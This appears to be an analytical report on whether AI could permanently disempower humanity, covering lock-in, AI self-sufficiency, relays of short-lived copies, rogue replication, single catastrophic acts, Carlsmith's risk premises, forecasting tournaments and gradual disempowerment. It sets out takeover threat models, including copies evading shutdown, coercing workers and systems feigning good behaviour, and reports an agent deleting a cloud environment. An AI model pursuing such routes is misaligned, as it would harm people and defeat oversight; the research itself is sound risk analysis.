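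Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make lasting control technically feasible. The goals of human institutions drift as founders die and members change. A digital system can store an exact description of its goals, keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. They thought that an institution built from such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself, which is a demanding condition. They explain how a dominant power could last, but not how an AI would become dominant.

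Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he lists this idea among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Lasting disempowerment requires only that humans stay excluded from power, which is less than this kind of lock-in. If one group of AI systems overthrew another every fifty years, no group would hold power for long and no set of goals would last, but people might never regain control. Conflict within a regime could help people by giving them allies or an opening, but it wouldn't automatically return power to them.

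To stay in control, AI systems also need a continuing supply of chips and electricity. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that one side can make the other lose a conflict without winning it. If everybody on Earth died today, the power plants would stop, and so would the AI systems that depend on them.

In January 2026 Cotra defined a *completely self-sufficient AI population* as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid and data centres, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings to house them. Over longer periods the population would also need new materials and energy sources, and protection from rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Almost all of this work would have to continue indefinitely, because equipment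 wears out.

Estimates of when AI could become self-sufficient vary widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

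Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee once visited a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He expects that humanoid robots will need to have better hands, last longer and be cheaper to repair. After that, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to the hundred million or more robots that would be needed. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly.

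Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's examples usefully temper optimism about robots, but they come from ordinary businesses with thin margins, and demand for AI chips is much stronger. Neither forecast is based on a count of the jobs that people still do in producing AI, which Cotra would like someone to make.

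AI systems need full self-sufficiency only if they are to outlast humanity. An AI that ruled over living people could make them do the work, and Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control while depending on humans for key physical tasks. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee can imagine a society, a decade or more before robots could replace people, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

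Power is much harder for an AI system to hold if it depends on people. Any power station worker could strike or cut a cable, and the AI would have to persuade, pay or frighten millions of such workers year after year. If it needed only a few thousand, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Becoming more self-sufficient would therefore replace a difficult political task with maintenance, which must also continue indefinitely but involves fewer opponents.

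Even an AI that set out to kill everyone would have to sustain its actions, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Its author, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how AI might cause human extinction. They concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as its goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and conceal what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need the last ability because some people would survive the collapse of society, and killing them would take further action.

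### Many short-lived copies

All of this could go on for decades without any single agent running that long. A prison can hold someone for forty years with guards who work eight-hour shifts. Each guard reads the log, does the rounds and writes down anything unusual. Copies of an AI model could work the same way, each running for an hour and leaving notes for the next.

Carlsmith's definition of the AI systems he is worried about allows an agent that makes and carries out plans to consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans on its own. Its planning also need not be continuous. Barak and Edelman make a related point about computing. A large enough grid of cells can simulate any computer, even if each cell stores almost nothing and follows one fixed rule. Past a certain threshold, the resources of the whole system matter more than the abilities of each part.

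Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

Rogue replication shows how a population of AI copies might persist even if each copy is short-lived. The population grows if each copy starts more than one working successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If copies last a week and each starts an average of 1.1 successors, the population grows by 10% a week. Each copy's task of finding a machine, paying for it and installing the model has a definite end.

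A relay of copies works only if each copy's notes contain what the next one needs. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The job divides into short pieces if a newcomer can read the notes in ten minutes and carry on, but if the important knowledge is hard to write down, the newcomer will repeat old mistakes. Cotra thinks current agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that this explains their lower success rates on long, open-ended projects. So relays of copies probably work less well today than the prison comparison suggests.

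Opponents could also attack the relay. Reading the shared notes would reveal the copies' plans, and altering the notes could mislead every copy at once. Identical copies are likely to have the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one may defeat them all. To survive such attacks, a population of AI agents would have to notice them and change its methods, so its action would have to be adaptive as well as sustained.

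### How a large advantage changes the contest

An AI with a very large advantage could shorten the fighting. If it disarmed every rival before they could organise, there would be no long period of setback and recovery. It would still have to stop people from rearming, but if they had no weapons, factories or private communications, this might require only routine surveillance. The fourth step of the argument would then need weakening, because the AI would have to be able to defeat new attempts but might seldom have to do so.

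Building such an advantage could take years of sustained effort. An AI starting from a few stolen servers would have to acquire money, technology and allies while avoiding notice. But people might give it most of the advantage themselves. In the hypothetical takeover, companies and governments had already put the agents in charge of freight, power dispatch and administration for ordinary reasons, so the agents only had to cooperate and refuse to give up control. How long an AI would have to work toward lasting control therefore depends heavily on how much power people have already given it.

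### Why this doesn't require a long measured horizon

There is a strong case that holding power against determined opponents requires someone or something to keep acting. But this requires any one model to have a long time horizon only if the work can't be divided among copies that each do a short part of it. A model with a 12-hour horizon might take part in a campaign lasting years if its notes were good enough and other copies could repair its errors.

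A long time horizon on METR's software tasks wouldn't be enough either. A model could write a program that would take a person two weeks to write, yet fail at a task lasting less than an hour, such as convincing a suspicious bank clerk that it owns an account.

A very short measured horizon is still some evidence against a successful relay, because a model that loses track of most day-long projects will probably also write confusing notes and miss its predecessors' mistakes. This evidence gets weaker as models improve and as developers build better systems for sharing memory between runs. To conclude that a model is not autonomous enough to hold power, an evaluator would have to test groups of copies that share records and work for a long time against people trying to stop them.

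## Whether a single act could cause permanent loss

An AI has to take, defend and hold control only if opponents remain after a takeover. If one brief act left nobody able to fight back, the loss would be permanent even if the AI then stopped or broke down along with everything else.

Whether a single act could cause permanent loss depends mostly on what happens after it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a typical sequence for disasters that end in permanent loss. A harmful process takes effect and spreads, people fail to interrupt it, it becomes a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence, because showing that an AI could start a catastrophe doesn't show that the survivors couldn't repair the damage.

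### What counts as permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in a 2013 paper. A risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently ruin that life's prospects of a good future. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

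Of extinction, collapse and dystopia, only dystopia needs a ruler. Extinction leaves nobody to rule, and the survivors of a collapse might have no government larger than a village. Both are permanent even if no AI holds power. Neither Bostrom nor Ord says how long the cause has to last.

Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure humanity's "potential", and Carlsmith discusses the difficulty this creates in a footnote. One option is to look at the best future still open to humanity, however unlikely. But then very good futures remain "open" under a totalitarian regime, because the regime could choose them if it wanted to. Carlsmith compares this to his being free to jump out of a window, which he won't do. The other option is to take probabilities into account, which requires someone to estimate them. The same problem arises if a collapse leaves a few thousand survivors with a one in a million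 chance of rebuilding. Their loss is not strictly permanent, though it would be odd to call it recoverable.

The definitions also differ on who has to survive. Bostrom counts all intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. If AI systems killed every human and then built a civilisation worth having, humans would have suffered lasting disempowerment, but whether this was an existential catastrophe would be arguable.

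### An act that kills everyone or nearly everyone

Extinction is the clearest case in which an AI could cause permanent loss without continuing to operate. No one would be left to regroup, so the AI would not need to defend what it had gained. Even switching it off would not change the outcome once the act had become unstoppable.

To have this effect, though, the act would have to kill almost everyone. Reducing the world's population from about eight billion to 5,000 would mean killing all but one person in 1.6 million. Afterwards, at least three things would have to fail: people's efforts to stop the harm or protect themselves from it, the protection that distance gives remote communities, and any survivors' ability to feed themselves and raise children.

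Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, debated this question. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the contest's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing the last few people. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to groups with no outside contact. These people pose no threat to an AI and have few resources it would want, so it would have little reason to make the great effort to find them. Another team concluded that an AI would have to aim specifically at extinction to cause it.

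Other participants replied that an AI might invent technologies nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen content of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. This would affect people in the Sahara even if the AI had no interest in them. But it is hard to picture as a brief act, because changing the whole atmosphere would be an enormous industrial project, and people would have time to notice it and fight back.

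An act that starts a self-sustaining process is a more troubling possibility. The AI might act for only a day while the harm spread for months. In Apollo's terms, the persistence of the harm would be high even though the AI had stopped acting. People would have those months to respond, and the process wouldn't plan against them. A disease, for example, can evolve, but it can't learn what people intend to do and prepare for it. People would therefore have a much better chance than against an intelligent opponent, though they may still fail.

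If the act fell slightly short of killing everyone, an AI set on extinction would have to keep hunting the survivors, as Vermeer argued, and this would again require sustained, adaptive action. If the AI stopped instead, the survivors would face the problem of recovery.

A brief act may also need long preparation, and a bounded operation can still take two years. Carlsmith notes that developing advanced technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that infrastructure on this scale is hard to hide.

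An AI that depends on human workers for electricity would lose its power supply if it attacked humanity and removed those workers. A system with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason to wait until it can do without people. This dependence offers no protection against a system that malfunctions, has no goal of surviving, or is carrying out the wishes of someone who doesn't care whether it survives.

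### An act that destroys the capacity to recover

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is the best-known argument that small groups might one day be able to damage a whole civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, but Bostrom puts this down largely to luck, because nobody knows how to undo an invention.

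His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used them. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction.

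Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. This would be horrifying, but 85% of people could still be alive afterwards. So the hypothesis, if true, supports the claim that a brief act could cause one-off damage on a scale never seen before, but it doesn't establish that the damage would be permanent.

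A series of attacks could cause permanent loss even if civilisation could recover from any one of them. Suppose survivors rebuild and, a century or two later, rediscover the technology that ruined them. If the world is still semi-anarchic, someone will probably use it again. Civilisation might never get past that point, and each attack could be carried out by a different actor.

Bostrom's proposed remedies are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance, including, in the extreme case, surveillance of everyone. He recognises that these powers could be abused. Adopting them to rule out a devastating act might make a permanent dictatorship easier to establish.

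Research on recovery is mostly more hopeful. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez examined three hypothetical disasters. The first killed half the world's population and left infrastructure intact. The second killed 90%, badly damaged infrastructure and severely changed the climate. The third killed 99.99%, leaving around 800,000 people. She judged that each was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, though she was less confident about the more severe ones. Her main reason was that survivors could live on stored food and goods made for a much larger population while they learned to farm.

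Rodriguez asked whether people would die out within a few decades, but a species can survive for a hundred thousand years without rebuilding an industrial economy. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers long-term recovery and is fairly optimistic. Unlike the first farmers, survivors would start with domesticated crops, libraries, and many machines to take apart and copy. He is less confident that they would reindustrialise. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once, and it used coal that was easy to dig up, much of which is now gone. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written about how to restart civilisation, concluded in a 2015 essay that industrialising without it would be very difficult at the least.

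For the loss to be permanent, food stores would have to run out before survivors could grow enough to replace them. Books and skills would also have to disappear everywhere, or the survivors would have to lack the fuel, metal or numbers to use them. These conditions would have to last for as long as people existed, because a group that failed to rebuild in its first thousand years could still succeed thousands of years later. A single act is unlikely to cause this through destruction alone. It would have to change the conditions of life for a very long time, for instance by doing lasting damage to the climate or the soil.

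It is unclear how far history supports this optimism. The blog essay *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, and humanity recovered from both. But the deaths were spread over decades, and most people already grew their own food. Industrial society has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no example of recovery from such a collapse.

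This research also assumes that the cause of the disaster doesn't return to stop the rebuilding. If an AI survived and kept wrecking the survivors' power stations, the loss could last much longer, but that would again require sustained adaptive action by the AI.

### An act that removes all effective opposition

An AI might instead leave people alive but disable, in a single operation, everyone who could resist it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to allow complete world domination. With such a lead, an AI might defeat every army and government so quickly that they could not fight back.

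Carlsmith puts less weight than some writers do on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world, but he lists several advantages that AI systems might have in an armed conflict. They could keep backup copies of themselves, biological weapons wouldn't harm them, and they might have no "return address", meaning no home territory that an enemy could threaten to destroy in retaliation. Humans would also have advantages, notably that the world's infrastructure is built for them. He also warns against assuming that "better than human" means "arbitrarily capable". A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including their own AI systems.

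To succeed completely, the operation would have to work against every centre of power at once, including states that share no software, suppliers or allies. An operation that worked against 190 governments but failed against the few others would leave well-armed opponents who now knew about the threat.

Even if a single act succeeded completely in taking power, billions of people would still be alive and would know how to build radios, make weapons and elect leaders. If the AI then stopped acting, they would presumably form new governments within weeks or months, as people have done after lost wars and revolutions. The loss would be permanent only if all their attempts failed, which seems unlikely unless something kept preventing them. A single act could therefore let an AI take power almost instantly, but the AI would still have to hold that power to make the loss permanent.

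The exception is an act that changed people or their circumstances so that they could never organise again. Such an act is similar to destroying the capacity to recover, and the same doubts apply to it.

The case that permanent loss can happen without sustained action is strong in principle for extinction, weaker for collapse and weakest for the removal of opposition. No argument rules out a bounded act that causes extinction. The usual reasons for doubting that such an act is possible are practical, and better technology could weaken them.

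### Carlsmith's estimate of the step from damage to disempowerment

A few people have estimated how likely great damage is to become permanent loss. Carlsmith's 2021 report is the most useful source because it treats this step as a separate premise. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them.

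Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, then asked others to review the report, and twelve of their reviews are public. In 2023 the company Good Judgment collected forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
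|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
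| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' ranges for premises 2 to 6 leave out Nate Soares's answers because he grouped the premises differently. The range for premise 6 also leaves out an answer that may have been based on a misreading.

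Multiplying Carlsmith's first four figures gives a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI. The fifth premise reduces this to 5.4%. By his original estimate, humanity was somewhat more likely than not to recover from such damage. He raised his overall figure to more than 10% in May 2022 without publishing new numbers for the separate premises.

He thinks people might recover mainly because they learn from disasters. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might agree to ban some kinds of system. He cites nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the US to cut back nuclear power, perhaps too much. He also points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the US alone $16 trillion.

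Carlsmith names several ways this learning could fail. AI capabilities might improve too fast for anyone to act on the lessons. Safer systems might cost more or work less well, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. Some systems might behave well for years because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk, then change course once another disaster has weakened human institutions. In that last case, a one-off event could allow a takeover by systems that played no part in it.

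The 40% estimate applies to worlds in which capable systems are already deployed, are hard to make safe and are seeking power, so whatever did the damage is probably still active. It isn't the chance that any trillion-dollar disaster becomes permanent. An agent that wrecked a payment network and then had nothing left to do would meet none of these conditions, even if the damage reached a trillion dollars. The premise also covers the total damage from many systems over time, whereas one-off large damage comes from a single operation.

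*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats these premises as a leading formulation of the argument, but it drops the conditions and takes each premise as a separate claim. Carlsmith's original figure for the fifth premise was 40% with the conditions, and would be about 5% without them. A quoted probability of disempowerment is therefore unclear unless the writer says whether it is conditional.

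The reviewers' most useful disagreement was about how easy correction would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fifth premise 20%. He thought correction would be relatively easy because there would be many competing actors, better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. His exceptions were extremely fast progress or many systems keeping up a shared deception for a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the premise 95% and had little faith in civilisation's response. Soares expected only a narrow range of capability in which an AI could do enormous damage and still be correctable. If he is right, damage on this scale would rarely happen without permanent loss, because any system able to cause the damage could usually cause the loss too. One anonymous reviewer's estimates fit this view, with a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage and a 90% chance that such damage,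 if it happened, would lead to permanent loss.

The superforecasters went the other way on both steps. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about all the premises together. The product of a group's medians need not match its median for the whole, but a mismatch this large is a reason not to rely on any one of the figures. Carlsmith admits that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

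### What the 2022 tournament implied about survival

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, experts on particular risks, or experts on existential risk in general. They made separate forecasts for an AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and for human extinction caused by AI, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000.

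The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. We can compare these ratios with those for the other risks in Hadshar's summary.

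| Cause, by 2100 | Over 10% of people killed | Fewer than 5,000 left | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens (superforecasters) | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. But the share of catastrophes that superforecasters expected to leave no survivors was nearly ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely. They may have imagined an AI that keeps attacking after the first strike, whereas a nuclear war ends when the missiles run out. Or they may have believed that AI could invent a more thorough weapon. Either explanation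 is possible, so the forecasts are no evidence that a single act could cause permanent loss.

The shares are also rough. Each is the median of one set of answers divided by the median of another, which isn't the typical forecaster's own view of the odds, and the organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the contest. The share for AI was lower among people who were good at predicting what other participants would say, at about 5% for the top fifth of superforecasters. It also depends heavily on the date, and for superforecasters as a whole it was 1% by 2030 and 4% by 2050.

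The figures also don't measure recovery. A population of five thousand might eventually rebuild. If seven billion people lived forever under AI systems they couldn't remove, that would be lasting disempowerment with no deaths, and neither of the tournament's questions would count it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* warns that published estimates refer to different levels of severity, some to extinction and others to collapse or global catastrophe. Hadshar's table, for example, lists Carlsmith's 14% for trillion-dollar damage beside forecasts of 800 million deaths.

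There is little evidence so far about whose forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 questions that had been settled and found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk. Participants had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. These errors are a good reason to distrust the tournament's forecasts of when dangerous AI would arrive, but they are much less informative about whether people would survive an AI catastrophe.

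Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in the full results. Estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that. A figure like 0.38% may partly reflect the form of the question.

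Newer surveys often can't be used to judge recoverability, because they combine extinction and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question, and half of them gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and thinkers in a field that attracts people already worried about these risks, so their median is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more informative because it asks its expert panel separately about a smaller AI harm event and about AI directly killing more than 10% of the world's population. To learn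 how much of the danger comes from single acts, a survey would also have to ask whether the AI was still acting when the loss became permanent.

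## Lasting loss of control without a persistent AI

People might also lose control over the course of decades without any AI system ever trying to take it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose their influence over events, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Only the last step makes the loss permanent, because people who have merely delegated a decision may still be able to reverse it, replace the system, or reform the institution that uses it.

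If no AI is working to keep people out of power, their loss of control will last only if something else stops them from regaining it. That might be competition between firms and states, damage that builds up faster than anyone repairs it, or a small group of humans who use AI to rule everyone else.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up regardless of what anyone does. Under this definition, which doesn't mention power over AI, people lose control if anything breaks their means of getting what they want, even if no AI gains control. A truck driver who skids on a wet road, for example, loses control of the truck without anything else gaining it.

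Chin and colleagues define control using a function *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system for pursuing it, such as a thermostat, a company or a government. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. In these terms, humanity would be permanently disempowered if no available system met this test for the goals that shape civilisation, and people could never build one that did.

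Being in control has four requirements. A government might want to make sure nobody in the country goes hungry, and rely on AI systems to order, store and transport food.

The government must be able to set and change its goals. If war threatens, for example, ministers may want to build up food reserves instead of keeping food cheap. They could lose the ability to make such a change if the purchasing system were too expensive to alter, or if they had got used to accepting whatever it recommended.

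It also needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Officials have to know how much grain is in the warehouses, for example, then choose a response to a shortage and send trucks. False stock figures would break the loop even if the rest of it worked.

The third requirement is *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to handle disturbances from the environment. A ministry that can cope with a failed harvest may not cope if a port strike and ten thousand forged reports of shortages come in the same week. AI can cause this kind of failure by adding to the disturbances or by leading the ministry to dismiss the staff who used to handle them.

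Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole. If wholesalers' AI agents make more money by selling grain abroad, people at home may go hungry even though every agent does what its owner intended.

No AI in this example seeks power, and none has to run for more than a few minutes at a time. Chin and colleagues cite reports of a similar but much smaller failure in December 2025, when an Amazon coding agent deleted and rewrote the environment behind one of the company's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The agent disrupted other people's control without gaining lasting control itself.

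However, this definition makes losing control an everyday event, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge with their examples of missed trains and lost elections. Showing that AI can cause people to lose control in this sense is therefore easy, and it is little evidence that the loss could be permanent. They argue that what matters is whether a failure dies out or spreads to higher-level goals. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because the iceberg opened five.

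For humanity as a whole, they worry that too many institutions will depend on the same few AI systems and fail together. By one estimate they cite, three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025. A shared fault could do great damage, but engineers could still fix it, so the loss would be permanent only if something kept people from making repairs.

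### When institutions stop needing people

Competition might cause a lasting loss of control even without a persistent AI, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. One reason is that people steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, that the institutions can't run without people.

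In the US, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore have to pay people to make things, and have to sell things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them.

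If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop depending on people in this way. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People who expect machines to take over a job stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what people need. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. An ideology that AI systems can spread no longer depends on the survival of its human followers.

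People could try to use one institution to correct another, for example by passing laws to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken these efforts, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. People could lose control this way without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

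Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well on dividends or a basic income while losing their say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. People might not foresee either outcome. In the authors' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

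Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of interactions between many agents, in which people lose jobs and eventually autonomy. Chin notes that AI developers typically base their capability assessments on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. These assessments cover one model at a time, so they could easily miss harm that comes from how thousands of firms use many models.

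The process continues because firms remain under pressure to compete, even as individual firms and AI systems come and go. Institutions would also do most of the adapting to obstacles. If a parliament taxed automation heavily, firms would look for loopholes, move abroad or campaign for repeal. AI systems might do each piece of that work in an hour, without any of them pursuing a goal from one month to the next.

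Gradual disempowerment probably requires AI that is good at long tasks, whether as single systems or as groups of copies. People lose their bargaining power only if AI can replace them in nearly everything, and much human work consists of long, connected tasks, such as managing a building project or realising months later that a decision was wrong. If AI could do only the short pieces, people would probably still have to connect them, and those people could go on strike. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI that can do long tasks while people are trying to stop it, because for most of the process people are paying for the work.

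The case for permanence is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but if AI systems still obey their owners and the owners are human, people could agree to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that agreement is the difficult part. Any firm or country that acted before the others would fall behind, and AI might by then have so much influence over culture that people found it harder to organise. This explains well why recovery might take a very long time, but for the loss to be permanent, something would also have to remove the option of agreeing later.

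Human extinction would make the loss of control permanent, and Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible result of absolute disempowerment. AI systems that had come to own themselves might also make the loss last by refusing to give up their resources. But they would then be defending their position against people trying to regain control, and the gradual account was supposed to explain lasting disempowerment without such sustained, adaptive action by AI.

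### Whether institutions would adapt in time

One objection is that institutions notice and correct their mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as a global example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

Companies have also reversed decisions to replace people with AI. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna reduced its workforce, but service then got worse, particularly in unusual cases. Its chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far, and the company began hiring again.

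These cases are encouraging, but Klarna could change course because its customers were people who could complain or leave, and because some people still knew how to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect both conditions to erode. Some early evidence suggests that skills can fade. Chin and colleagues cite a study that found signs that doctors who regularly used AI to help them find precancerous growths in the bowel had become less skilled at detecting them.

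Historical evidence can't settle the disagreement. Governments have stripped people of property and rights many times, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies can change radically within a few years. But they argue that such regimes still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Every past recovery therefore happened while regimes relied on people, and AI might remove that reliance. The record is a good reason to expect that people would correct many problems early on, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so once institutions no longer depended on them.

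The conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki list suggest that one practical way to tell how far the process has gone is to check whether people still have the right to overrule an AI system, a workable replacement for it, and an institution able to make the change. A hospital that hands its scheduling to AI but still does it by hand one week a year has lost little control, even though it has delegated a lot. If nobody there could do the scheduling any more, the right to overrule the system would be much less useful.

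### Damage that builds up faster than repair

In the gradual account, people could lose control while the economy booms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route through societal breakdown. It contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which one abrupt event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, with an "accumulative" hypothesis. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

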